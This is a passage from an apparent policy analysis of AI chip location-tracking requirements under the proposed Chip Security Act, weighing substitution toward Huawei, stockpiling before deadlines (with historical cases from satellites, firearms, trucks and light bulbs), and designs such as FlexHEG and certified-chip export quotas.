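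IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, while all other suppliers shipped about 640,000 more. Huawei accounted for less than 272,000 of that increase. Other suppliers therefore more than replaced Nvidia's lost shipments by number of chips, but comparing computing power would require knowing which models were shipped. Demand was also growing, so some of the extra chips went to customers who would have wanted them even if Nvidia's sales had not fallen.

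### What a Huawei buyer gives up

Xu concedes that a single Ascend, Huawei's AI chip, is weaker than an imported one, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. His selling point is that nobody abroad can cut off the supply. This would appeal to a buyer who fears a change in American export rules but doesn't mind reporting where its chips are.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, in clusters of up to hundreds of thousands. That suits customers with cheap electricity and plenty of floor space. The planned Ascend 970 would have 288 GB of memory in 2028, the same amount as Nvidia's B300, which was already on sale in 2025. Its announced memory bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes a second is higher than the B300's, so its later release may matter less for work limited by how fast chips can move data to and from memory.

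Software has been a bigger obstacle for many buyers. Most AI developers wrote their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Tom's Hardware reported in mid-2026 that Huawei's equivalent, CANN, was substantially behind. Huawei's chip-design arm argues that this barrier has weakened over the past 18 months as developers rely less on CUDA's special functions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year, recently released tools to help others use them, which makes switching easier for other customers, including those outside China.

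When Nvidia's H20 and Huawei's Ascend 910B were both openly on sale in 2024, the Chinese chip cost more. Reuters reported in May that dealers were selling the H20 for about 100,000 yuan and the 910B for more than 120,000. Nvidia had cut the H20's price to compete. Buyers may have chosen the 910B for its faster arithmetic or for a secure supply, so the price difference doesn't show that they paid extra to avoid American control.

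Training the largest models remains the hardest work to move from Nvidia chips to Chinese ones. The Straits Times article *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that after the November rule on remote computing, the Chinese developer Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next flagship model. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. If Huawei's chips were a ready substitute for rented Nvidia ones, losing the rentals would not have delayed these companies so much.

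### Whether Huawei can supply more

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is now considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget, which includes rentals and related hardware, to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, and none of the three has settled on an amount. The Straits Times' sources attribute the shift to the new limits on remote access rather than to tracking.

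At the 910B's 2024 price, 15 billion yuan would buy about 125,000 chips, more than a fifth of what Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026. Prices have probably changed, and Tencent also buys from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. But the sum is large for a supplier already short of chips. The Straits Times' sources say domestic production can't keep pace with demand, and Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment is expected to slow. Part of the demand that leaves Nvidia will therefore disappear or be delayed instead of moving to Huawei.

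Some of Huawei's earlier supply may also be hard to repeat. CSIS relays an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In November 2026, TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers after American rules tightened again. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has faced limits on expanding. According to 2025 reports, China aimed to triple its output of AI chips in 2026, but Huawei's shipments in the first half of that year were less than double those of a year before.

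Buyers outside China can't switch to Huawei in large numbers for now. According to Xu, the company can't meet demand at home and has no plan for large exports, though it supplies limited quantities to a few foreign customers. A data centre in Jakarta that wants 10,000 Ascends to avoid an American location check will probably not get them in 2027. This shortage is the strongest point for supporters of the Chip Security Act, but it is temporary if Chinese manufacturing catches up. A rule that doesn't threaten American market share while Huawei is short of chips could reduce it in five years.

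### Buyers outside China

There is little public evidence of buyers elsewhere choosing or rejecting AI chips because of tracking. The clearest statement comes from Richard Rudometkin, sales chief of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the company would gladly adopt Nvidia's monitoring software if it helped customers get approval for chips. He complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced delays from another layer of compliance.

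One reseller's view is weak evidence about its customers, and the reseller has a business with Nvidia to protect. Still, the reasoning should apply widely, because a feature that improves a buyer's chance of getting scarce chips can be worth its burden. In a case that concerned suppliers rather than a tracking feature, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, accepted a much larger condition when it told the Financial Times in 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners.

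CSIS cites the F-35 fighter as a warning. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from purchases of the jet, partly over concerns about American control through its software. Rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy also played a part, and CSIS doesn't estimate how many lost sales each reason explains. The comparison also makes the foreign alternatives in chips look stronger than they are. European countries can buy a European fighter, but none of the countries CSIS names as likely winners has a company selling AI chips on a scale close to that of Nvidia or Huawei.

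Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies is its own policy, so a provider that objects could buy from AMD, an American rival, instead of turning to a foreign supplier. The Chip Security Act would remove that option by covering every American maker's advanced chips. Nvidia may therefore have more to lose from acting alone than from a law, which could help explain why its resistance has softened.

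Nvidia's revenue may not fall at first when buyers leave. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rules could take $44 billion to $62 billion from Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following year. Kress replied that the rules would have no effect on total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. As long as customers are waiting, a governed chip that one buyer rejects will go to another. The rival supplier still gains a customer and money to improve its next product, so Nvidia's revenue is a poor guide to how much it is losing to competitors.

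### Satellites without American parts

In March 1999 the United States began to regulate commercial communications satellites as munitions. A foreign buyer of a satellite with American parts needed the State Department's permission to move it, and in practice could not launch it on a cheap Chinese rocket. The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, responded with satellites it advertised as free of parts covered by the arms regulations. Chinese rockets launched several of them from 2005.

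The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, said the US share of commercial satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. That period begins four years before the rule, so the rule can't account for the whole fall. Demand also slumped after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, and European manufacturers were merging into stronger competitors. The world ordered only about 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so each order made up about five percentage points of the total.

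The association put the loss from 1999 to 2009 at $21 billion, or about $2 billion a year. In a 2014 Commerce Department survey, space companies attributed between $988 million and $2 billion of lost sales from 2009 to 2012 to export controls, or at most $500 million a year. The estimates cover different periods and products, but attributing most of a fall in market share to the rule will tend to produce a higher figure than asking companies which sales they lost.

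The European satellites were good enough to replace American ones and their makers could build more, two conditions that Huawei struggles to meet abroad. American parts also imposed a concrete burden by ruling out a cheaper launch, whereas a location check imposes nothing comparable on an honest owner. Buyers could not easily verify which parts a satellite contained. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports that included parts for the supposedly unrestricted satellites, and Thales Alenia discontinued the line.

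### Cloud services after 2013

Edward Snowden's revelation in June 2013 that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from large technology companies gave foreign customers a stronger reason for distrust than a location check would. Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, forecast that American cloud providers would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. For the lower figure, Castro assumed that they would eventually lose 10% of the foreign market to competitors, and for the higher one, 20%. An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the loss to the wider industry could reach $180 billion.

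Castro used a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Of the respondents outside the United States, 10% had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56% said they were less likely to use one. But revenue at Amazon's cloud business, the largest, rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. European providers' share of the European cloud market fell by about half between 2017 and 2022, according to Synergy Research Group.

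American companies might have grown faster without the disclosures, so this growth doesn't prove that the disclosures did no harm. The companies also responded by building data centres in Europe and encrypting more of their traffic, which gave customers less reason to leave. But a lasting move to European suppliers as large as the higher forecasts predicted should have been visible in market shares. Customers who said in a survey that they distrusted American providers mostly kept buying from them, probably because the alternatives offered less.

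Hardware sales in China fell more visibly. Cisco, the American network equipment maker, reported that its orders there dropped by 18% in the quarter ending in October 2013. Its orders fell by even more in Brazil and Russia, where the company blamed broader economic weakness. China was already encouraging state enterprises to replace foreign equipment, and a US congressional committee had given Beijing a reason to retaliate a year earlier by urging American companies to avoid Huawei. Distrust of American technology was probably one cause of Cisco's losses in China, but the orders alone can't show how much it contributed.

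## Stockpiling and prices of goods exempted from past bans

A buyer who distrusts a coming rule can buy early from the same supplier. Rules for new products often exempt existing units, so an announced deadline gives people a reason to stock up before it. These exempt units are called grandfathered goods. Their value after the rule takes effect depends largely on how many units makers produced in advance.

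### Why the later price can rise or collapse

Suppose a government announces that it will ban making a product after next year but still allow sales of units made before the deadline. After the deadline, 200 people will want one, and the most each will pay is spread evenly between $0 and $2,000. If makers have set aside *S* units, the highest price at which they all sell is $2,000 − $10*S*. Each unit costs $800 to make and another 10% to finance and store for a year, so a speculator must sell it for $880 to break even.

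With the same ban and the same buyers, the price depends on how many extra units factories can produce. At 112 units, the price is $880 and owners break even. At 60, the price is $1,400 and owners gain $520 per unit. At 160, the price is $400 and owners lose $480 per unit.

Makers decide how much to produce without knowing how much will be made in total. If the price climbs towards $1,400 before the deadline, every maker has a reason to add a shift. A high price before a ban therefore shows only that people expect scarcity, and it can lead makers to produce so much that the scarcity never occurs.

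### American assault weapons in 1994

On 13 September 1994, the United States banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns, known as assault weapons, and of magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Guns and magazines made before that date were exempt. The ban expired ten years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* (2004).

*Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999) tracked advertised prices before and after the law. Prices of AR-15 rifles, their copies and their legal substitutes at least doubled in the year before the ban, then fell to near their 1992 level and stayed there until at least mid-1996. Prices of SWD pistols rose by about 47% and fell by about 20% the following year, which left them about 18% higher than before the increase.

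Overproduction helps explain the collapse. Roth and Koper estimate that output of five categories of assault weapons and their legal substitutes reached about 204,000 in 1994, up from an average of 91,000 a year from 1989 to 1993. The extra 113,000 guns equal about 15 months of normal production, although some were substitutes made after the ban. A general boom in gun sales can't explain the surge, because output of two cheap pistol brands that the ban did not cover fell by 35%.

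Buyers could also switch to the substitutes. Replacing a rifle's pistol grip with a thumbhole in the stock was enough to make some banned models legal. Production of AR-15-type rifles halved after the ban, but by 1999–2000 it was about a quarter above its 1993–94 level.

Yearly prices moved less than advertised ones. The table shows them after inflation, with 1993 set at 100.

| Year | Assault rifles | Assault pistols | Large handgun magazines | Large rifle magazines |
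|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 116 | 103 | 146 | 173 |
| 1995 | 131 | 104 | 227 | 135 |
| 1996 | 104 | 102 | 195 | 154 |
| 1997 | 104 | 100 | 210 | 127 |
| 1998 | 103 | 103 | 179 | 112 |

In these figures, assault rifle prices peaked at 31% above their 1993 level rather than doubling, partly because a yearly average smooths out a spike that lasts only months. Assault pistol prices hardly changed, but the price of cheap pistols outside the ban fell about 13% between 1994 and 1999, so assault pistols became about 13% more expensive relative to them.

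Handgun magazines stayed expensive for longer than rifle magazines. Some major handgun makers, including Glock and Ruger, had nearly run out of exempt magazines by 1995, even though Americans had about 25 million large magazines of all kinds. Rifle owners could use military surplus magazines. Between 1994 and 1998, importers also brought in about 790,000 foreign magazines made before the ban, apparently mostly for rifles.

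The supply of exempt magazines was not fixed, because it included old magazines in other countries. Importers brought in nearly 3.7 million more in 1999, and American officials had no easy way to check when a foreign magazine was made. Legacy AI chips could cross borders in the same way if a rule exempted chips made before a certain date.

Criminal use of assault weapons fell at first despite the larger stock of guns. Police requests to trace assault weapons dropped by 20% from 1994 to 1995, while all trace requests dropped by 11%. Roth and Koper infer that dealers and collectors were holding most of the surplus. Police trace only some of the guns they seize, but assault weapons also fell as a share of all guns recovered, by 29% in St. Louis and 24% in Boston. Use of large magazines did not show the same drop in Baltimore, where about 14% of the guns that police linked to violent crimes had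 a large magazine in 1993 and about the same share did in 2002–03.

A surplus of AI chips would probably reach users sooner than the surplus guns did, because an idle chip soon becomes obsolete, while a stored rifle can keep its value for decades.

### Machine guns after 1986

Congress restricted the civilian stock of machine guns much more tightly than that of assault weapons. Under a law of 19 May 1986, private owners may trade only machine guns that were federally registered by that date. The House of Representatives had added this provision on 10 April, so makers had less than six weeks to respond. Some hurried to register guns and conversion parts, but no surplus comparable to that of 1994 followed. In 2016 the federal firearms agency counted about 176,000 machine guns that civilians could trade, fewer than the number of assault weapons and substitutes made in 1994 alone.

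There is no official price series, but collectors usually put the price of an M16 at around $1,000 in the mid-1980s and $25,000 or more in the early 2020s. These prices are approximate and vary with a gun's maker and condition. Consumer prices nearly tripled over that period, so the real price rose roughly ninefold, or about 6% a year. Police departments can still buy new machine guns for a small fraction of the civilian price, so most of that gap must come from an old gun's legal status.

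The ban's short notice prevented a glut of exempt guns. Buyers had no close legal substitute because no lawful modification allows fully automatic fire. The register lists each gun individually, so nobody can easily pass off a new one as exempt. A cryptographic identity could serve the same purpose for AI chips, but many legacy chips lack one.

### Diesel trucks before the 2007 standard

In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised strict emission limits for heavy diesel engines, starting with model year 2007. It expected the limits to add $3,230 to a truck's price at first and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and industry analysts expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000, on trucks that could cost well over $100,000. Trucking companies had years to decide whether to buy trucks before the limits took effect, which the industry calls a pre-buy.

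*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) compared monthly American sales from 1991 to 2015 with the sales predicted from the economy, oil prices, the season and the year. Sales were about 4,452 a month above the prediction in the seven months before the standard and 5,226 a month below it in the seven months after. The increase and the drop are statistically indistinguishable in size, which suggests that the deadline led buyers to purchase earlier but not to purchase more overall. The extra sales before the standard total 31,164, the same figure given in Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018).

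Other estimates are higher. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge 2007) reported that industry analysts put the pre-buy at around 55,000 trucks. NADA, an association of American vehicle dealers, cites a consultancy's figure of 104,077. The dealers had a commercial interest in showing that the standard disrupted the market.

Another rough check comes from Work Truck's *New emissions rules promise disruption in truck sales*, which reports that the analyst Kenny Vieth expected North American factories to build 358,000 heavy trucks in 2006 and 207,000 in 2007. Each truck bought early adds one to the 2006 total and takes one from 2007. If early buying explained the whole forecast drop of 151,000, buyers would have bought about 75,500 trucks early.

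The lowest estimate is probably too low. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins date the standard to July 2007, but FleetOwner's *To pre-buy or not* (2005) put the engine changeover in January 2007. If January is right, most of their seven months of extra sales came after the changeover, when dealers were still selling trucks with older engines. Their model also adjusts separately for each calendar year, so it would miss extra sales spread evenly through 2006. The result also depends on the period chosen, with totals between about 11,000 and 44,000 for periods of four to eight months.

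ERM (2022), an environmental research group, found no evidence that buying ahead of four emission standards, including the 2007 one, affected employment in truck manufacturing. Vieth dismissed as nonsense the broader claim that no pre-buys had occurred (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys*, 2022). Sales could still have shifted without much change in employment, because manufacturers can meet a rush with overtime and existing stock. *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation* (Lam and Bausell, 2007) found that truck production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before a 2002 standard, which is also evidence of early buying.

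### Light bulbs in Germany

Households can store light bulbs for decades at almost no cost. From September 2009, the European Union barred makers and importers from supplying new 100-watt incandescent bulbs and all frosted ones, and it extended the ban to weaker bulbs in stages until 2012. Mills and Schleich (2013) explain in *Household Transitions to Energy Efficient Lighting* that shops could still sell their remaining stock.

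German sales of incandescent bulbs rose by 17% in the first quarter of 2009, according to the Federal Environment Agency's *Hoarding light bulbs is nonsense* (2009). Mills and Schleich put the rise for the first half of the year at 34%, which implies a second-quarter rise of about 50% if sales in the first two quarters of 2008 were about equal. As the EU ban approached, some retailers reported that sales of 100-watt bulbs had risen by 600% since the end of July, according to China Daily's *Hoarding energy-guzzling bulbs ahead of EU ban* (2009).

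Other countries faced the same deadline, but their sales fell in the first quarter, by 8.6% in France, 22.5% in Britain and 34.5% in the Netherlands. British retailers had already begun to withdraw the bulbs voluntarily, leaving fewer to hoard. Germans also seem to have disliked the replacements more than other Europeans did. IEEE Spectrum's *Deutschland Devours the Last of Its 100-Watt Incandescent Bulbs* (2010) reports that sales of compact fluorescent bulbs fell by 5% in Germany by Christmas 2009 but rose by 30% across Europe.

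One couple near Frankfurt bought 3,000 incandescent bulbs, which they thought would last the rest of their lives. An average German home has about 25 lamps, and an incandescent bulb lasts about 1,000 hours. Even if every lamp were on for three hours a day, the couple's supply would last about 110 years.

Using a 2012 survey covering more than 1,600 bulb replacements, Mills and Schleich found that the ban sped up the switch to efficient lighting but that storing bulbs slowed it. In *Consumer stockpiling in response to the U.S. EISA "light bulb ban"*, Dong and Klaiber (2019) found that stockpiling before a similar American rule raised weekly sales of 100-watt bulbs by 96.9% per store. Because the rule initially covered only those bulbs, they could use other bulbs for comparison. They estimated that stockpiling cost American consumers $199 million to $589 million in lost energy savings.

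### Why people keep old goods longer

A rule can also increase the use of old goods after the deadline, even if nobody has stockpiled them. The economist Howard Gruenspecht showed in 1982 that stricter standards for new cars make people keep old ones longer. The standards make new cars more expensive, so more buyers choose used ones. This raises the value of used cars, and owners wait longer to scrap them.

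Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins work through the same effect for trucks. A company buys a new truck only if the income it expects, after running costs, covers the purchase price. If the price of new trucks rises by one dollar, the yearly income from a truck has to rise by

*r*/(1 − *e*^(−*rT*)) dollars

before new trucks are worth buying again. Here *r* is the interest rate and *T* is the truck's life in years. With 5% interest and a 15-year life, a price rise of $10,000 requires about $950 more a year. Companies hold off buying until a shortage of trucks has pushed freight rates up by that much.

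Old trucks earn the higher rates too. An owner retires a truck when it costs more to run than it brings in. If the running cost grows by $1,900 a year as the truck ages, the extra $950 keeps it on the road about six months longer. Early buying at first leads owners to retire their oldest trucks sooner, because the extra new trucks push freight rates down.

Gruenspecht's simulations of American emission standards for 1981 cars suggested that tightening the standards could increase some emissions for several years, because more of the dirtiest cars would stay in use. In a 2015 study of American used cars, Jacobsen and van Benthem estimated that a 10% rise in a car's value reduces scrappage by about 7%. At that rate, longer use of old cars would cancel 13% to 16% of the fuel savings expected from fuel-economy standards.

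Longer use of old vehicles, Gruenspecht's effect, may also have weakened the 2007 truck standard. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) finds that the EPA underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons. The study checked assumptions about scrappage, sales, vehicle use and emission rates, so the total doesn't isolate the effect of longer use.

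### Chinese orders before chip controls

Chinese internet companies have tried to buy ahead of American export controls at least twice. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. At the same price of $10,000 each, the second order would be about 400,000 chips. Distributors' prices for the A800 had risen by more than 50%.

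The United States announced restrictions on the A800 and H800 on 17 October 2023. They were due to take effect after 30 days, but within a week the government told Nvidia to apply them immediately. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might have to cancel up to $5 billion of orders for the following year.

Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $1.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2023 to $4.0 billion in the quarter ending in October, then fell to $1.9 billion. This resembles the rise and fall in truck sales, but China's share of Nvidia's total revenue was about 22% in both the April and October quarters, so sales to China grew only as fast as Nvidia's sales worldwide. The Chinese companies may have wanted a larger stockpile, but Nvidia had few chips to spare because so many other customers were waiting.

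Some companies said they had stockpiled chips. In November 2023, Tencent said it had enough for at least two more generations of its main AI model, and Baidu said its reserves would last one or two years. Kai-Fu Lee said his start-up, 01.AI, had enough for about 18 months. All three had reason to reassure investors or customers.

The second rush was for the H20. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025, according to The Information. That would be about 1.1 million chips at the 2024 dealer price of about 100,000 yuan ($14,000). Buyers feared new controls, but DeepSeek's success had also increased demand.

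When the US began requiring a licence for H20 chips in April 2025, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of them that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose a further $8 billion of sales the next quarter. These amounts total $15.1 billion, which makes the reported $16 billion of orders plausible and suggests that buyers received less than a third of their orders before the control took effect.

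These orders probably overstate how many chips the same companies would stockpile to avoid a governance feature, which would leave new chips on sale.

### How far ahead a chip buyer would stock up

Buying early makes sense only if it costs less than what the buyer would lose by waiting. Suppose the buyer expects to lose *U* on each unit bought after the deadline. If a unit costs *P*, and holding it costs a share *h* of that price each year in interest and lost value, the buyer should stock up at most

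*U*/(*hP*) years

ahead. The next table applies this to bulbs, trucks and AI chips. The buyers' losses for chips come from the earlier numerical example, except the cautious buyer's $500, which is an assumption like the holding costs for bulbs and trucks.

| Good and buyer | Price | Loss from waiting | Yearly holding cost | Longest time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb, household that dislikes the replacements | €1 | €4 | 5% | 80 years |
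| Heavy truck | $100,000 | $7,000–10,000 | 20% | 4–6 months |
| AI chip, cautious buyer | $30,000 | $500 | 48% | 2 weeks |
| AI chip, privacy-minded buyer | $30,000 | $10,000 | 48% | 8 months |
| AI chip, evader | $30,000 | $20,000 | 48% | 17 months |

The holding cost for chips includes 10% for financing and 38% for lost value, assuming that a chip's value falls in step with its speed relative to new chips, whose speed doubles every 1.43 years. If memory bandwidth matters more than speed, the holding cost falls to about 29% and the evader could stock up 28 months ahead. A buyer who can use extra chips immediately can also buy further ahead, because the chips earn money while they age. But running them takes electricity and data centre space, which may be harder to get than the chips.

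The evader's 17-month stockpile is similar to the reserves that Chinese companies claimed to have in 2023. Those companies faced a ban on sales, which would deprive even an honest buyer of all the benefit of a new chip.

#### Notice

The one-year deadline in Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act already gives the privacy-minded buyer in the example more time than they can use, so extending it would add little to that buyer's stockpile, though an evader could use the extra time to stockpile more. Immediate restrictions prevent a last-minute rush, but buyers may start stockpiling as soon as they suspect a rule is coming, as they did with the A800 and H20.

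#### Production capacity

Chipmakers can't double production within a year, as the makers of assault weapons did. Nvidia already has customers waiting, so most chips that go into one buyer's stockpile would otherwise have gone to another buyer. This makes a glut unlikely, but evaders could still stockpile chips.

Suppose a maker sells 100,000 chips a month, of which evaders buy 5,000. To build up a 17-month reserve, the evaders need 85,000 extra chips, or about 7,100 a month for a year. If production did not increase, their share of sales would rise from 5% to about 12%, and other buyers would wait longer or pay more. A regulator who looked only at the maker's total sales would not notice the change.

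#### Durability and obsolescence

A machine gun registered in 1986 still does what its owner wants, so its price could keep rising for decades, but a stockpiled AI chip becomes obsolete long before it wears out. An exempt chip's price is therefore more likely to jump around the deadline and then decline, unless computing becomes so scarce that even old chips gain value, as A100s did in China.

Gruenspecht's effect would be small if the feature hardly burdened most buyers. With 10% interest and a four-year life, a burden of $1,000 on every new chip would raise the income a new chip must earn by about $300 a year. An A100 has about one-seventh of a B300's speed at 16-bit arithmetic, so it would earn only about $40 more a year, which would hardly delay its retirement.

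#### Resale

A trader who stockpiled rifles in 1994 could lawfully sell them after the ban. Huizenga's text would remove much of the profit from speculating in chips abroad, because even old chips would need a security mechanism when they change hands, but it would not stop companies from stockpiling chips for their own use.

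## Policies that make governed chips the better purchase

A company that stockpiles old chips before a deadline has decided that governed chips are the worse purchase. Governments and chipmakers can change that decision by making governed chips less burdensome, more valuable, or cheaper, or by making ungoverned chips more expensive to own.

In the earlier example, the governed chip cost $30,000 and earned $50,000, while the ungoverned chip was half as fast and cost $4,000 more to run. The table shows how a change worth $5,000 per chip would affect the maximum price two kinds of buyer would pay for the ungoverned chip.

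| Change | Privacy-minded buyer will pay | Evader will pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11,000 | $21,000 |
| Privacy-minded buyer's burden falls by $5,000 | $6,000 | $21,000 |
| Governed chip earns $5,000 more | $6,000 | $21,000 |
| Governed chip costs $5,000 less | $6,000 | $21,000 |
| Ungoverned chip costs $5,000 more to run | $6,000 | $16,000 |

Improving the governed chip doesn't sway evaders, because it is useless to them and their alternative to the ungoverned chip is no chip. Only extra costs on the ungoverned chip reduce what they will pay for it.

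### A smaller burden

Signal-delay checks are the simplest way to keep the burden small, since they cost little and don't expose the owner's data. In September, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found them cheaper than the inspections or company attestations that the Chip Security Act would also accept, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest of the three to evade.

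Signal checks can also spare most owners an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them first and asking for a video tour or a visit only when something looks wrong. A video tour is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake. Signal checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

Many buyers will worry more about what else the reporting channel could do than about the signal. Letting them inspect the software helps, but a customer who checks the open-source part of Fleet Intelligence still has to trust Nvidia's cloud service and the chip's firmware.

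In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a small secure processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could block or encrypt it according to rules in its firmware. These rules might limit the computation in a single training run or require a licence for large jobs. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

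To protect owners, FlexHEG would let them audit its open-source design and compile the firmware themselves. The device would send nothing out without their permission, and could probably work without a network connection. A minimum number of authorised parties would have to sign each change to the rules. If five out of nine had to sign, for example, four could not impose a new restriction.

Shared control also creates a risk for owners. To keep the rules current, the secure processor might block the chip unless it received an update about every three months. Five of the nine parties could then shut down every chip by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips return at any time to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. Under that limit, a company that runs small models on single servers would lose nothing, but one that trains large models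 could lose most of the chips' value. The limit might not stop every evader, because advances in distributed training could let developers train a dangerous model across many small clusters, as Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window*.

No one yet knows how much FlexHEG would raise a chip's price or reduce its speed. Petrie and colleagues expected the research to take several years. They were building a prototype for under $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor, but did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. If a chip would earn $50,000 at full speed, a 10% slowdown would cost its owner $5,000. Every buyer would bear that loss, including those who don't object to being monitored.

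The law can also limit remote disabling. The Chip Security Act states only that it does not require kill switches. A stronger version would forbid anyone from disabling a lawfully owned chip without the owner's consent. This would require little change from Nvidia, since the company already advertises that its location software has no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025).

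Buyers also have to consider future laws. Infobae reports that Representative Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify an operating licence before connecting. If a buyer sees a 10% chance that a later rule will halve the value of a $50,000 chip, the expected loss is $2,500, regardless of the present law. One Congress can't bind the next, so a limit built into the hardware, like FlexHEG's basic rules, would be more credible than a statute. It would also be harder to undo if regulators later had a good reason to stop a chip.

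### Larger quotas for certified chips

For a company that can't get enough chips, easier access may be worth more than a milder governance feature. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Burga at the Institute for Progress, proposes a "High Security" certification that would give buyers of certified chips a larger export quota.

The proposal would have amended the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule let a company in a partly restricted country import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, worth about $42.5 million, each year without a licence. This exception had no country-wide limit, so a smuggler could use several shell companies to import more.

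Burga would have cut the limit to 200 in countries that the US trusted less or suspected of being smuggling routes, including India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. A company there could import up to 1,700 if the chips beyond the first 200 had the certification.

A chipmaker would have to show that its chip had at least one of two features. From 60 days after publication, it could apply under the draft text on the basis of location checks, which would have to let the exporter and BIS verify regularly, for example monthly, that the chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. From ten months after publication, a chip could also qualify by becoming much less useful for forbidden activities, for example by losing its operating licence or having its links to other chips slowed. The text joins the two features with "and/or", so it isn't clear whether location checks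 alone would still be enough after ten months.

The feature would also have to resist or reveal tampering, and bypassing it would have to be expensive. Burga suggests making the cost of a bypass proportional to the number of chips altered. Nvidia's mining limiter didn't meet this standard, because one free program bypassed it on every card.

BIS would certify each chip model once instead of reviewing every shipment, and could speed up approval for mechanisms it had already accepted. Chipmakers would have to prove that their features worked, and the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would help BIS judge the evidence. Exporters would have to report any sign that somebody had bypassed a feature, and BIS could revoke the certification. Revocation is a risk for buyers too, since a company that planned to import 1,700 chips might be able to import only 200.

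For a large buyer, the quota for certified chips could easily outweigh the burden of their governance features. Suppose a Malaysian company wants 1,000 chips and expects that burden to be $10,000 per chip. As in the earlier example, it gains $20,000 from each ordinary chip after paying for it, so it gains $10,000 from each certified one. If the company can combine the two quotas, it will buy 200 ordinary chips and 800 certified ones, and the certified chips will add $8 million to its gain. A company that wants only 200 chips has no reason to choose certified ones.

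Smugglers could try to stay under the lower limit by setting up more shell companies. Importing 10,000 ordinary chips would take 50 companies instead of six. At $5,000 each, the companies would cost about $25 per chip, up from $3, which is still trivial. But if each company independently had a 10% chance of getting caught, the chance that investigators would catch at least one would rise from 47% to over 99%.

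Burga argues that the proposal carries little risk because it only tightens controls. Even if every certified feature failed, companies could import no more chips than before. That was true under the January 2025 rule, but the Trump administration reversed the rule that May, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). The US could also try the idea under the remote-access rule of November 2026, which requires licences for exports to four of the six countries named above. But a licence-free quota for certified chips would loosen that rule, so a broken feature could leave the US with less control than it has now.

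Burga also says the scheme needs no additional government spending, while describing BIS as chronically underfunded and understaffed. Chipmakers can pay for the tests, but BIS would still need staff who can judge whether the tests are convincing.

Conditional exemptions have worked elsewhere. In 2016, BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if its owner encrypted it to a high standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet this standard and use their compliance to attract customers. This shows that an exemption can help create a market, but customers also wanted encryption for their own protection. A location check protects them less, so they would probably need a larger reward to accept one.

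*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar condition for whole countries. A state without a certified system for regulating advanced AI could not import the most advanced chips. States would have a strong incentive to comply while only a few companies can make such chips, but a state that refused would become a likely customer for Huawei.

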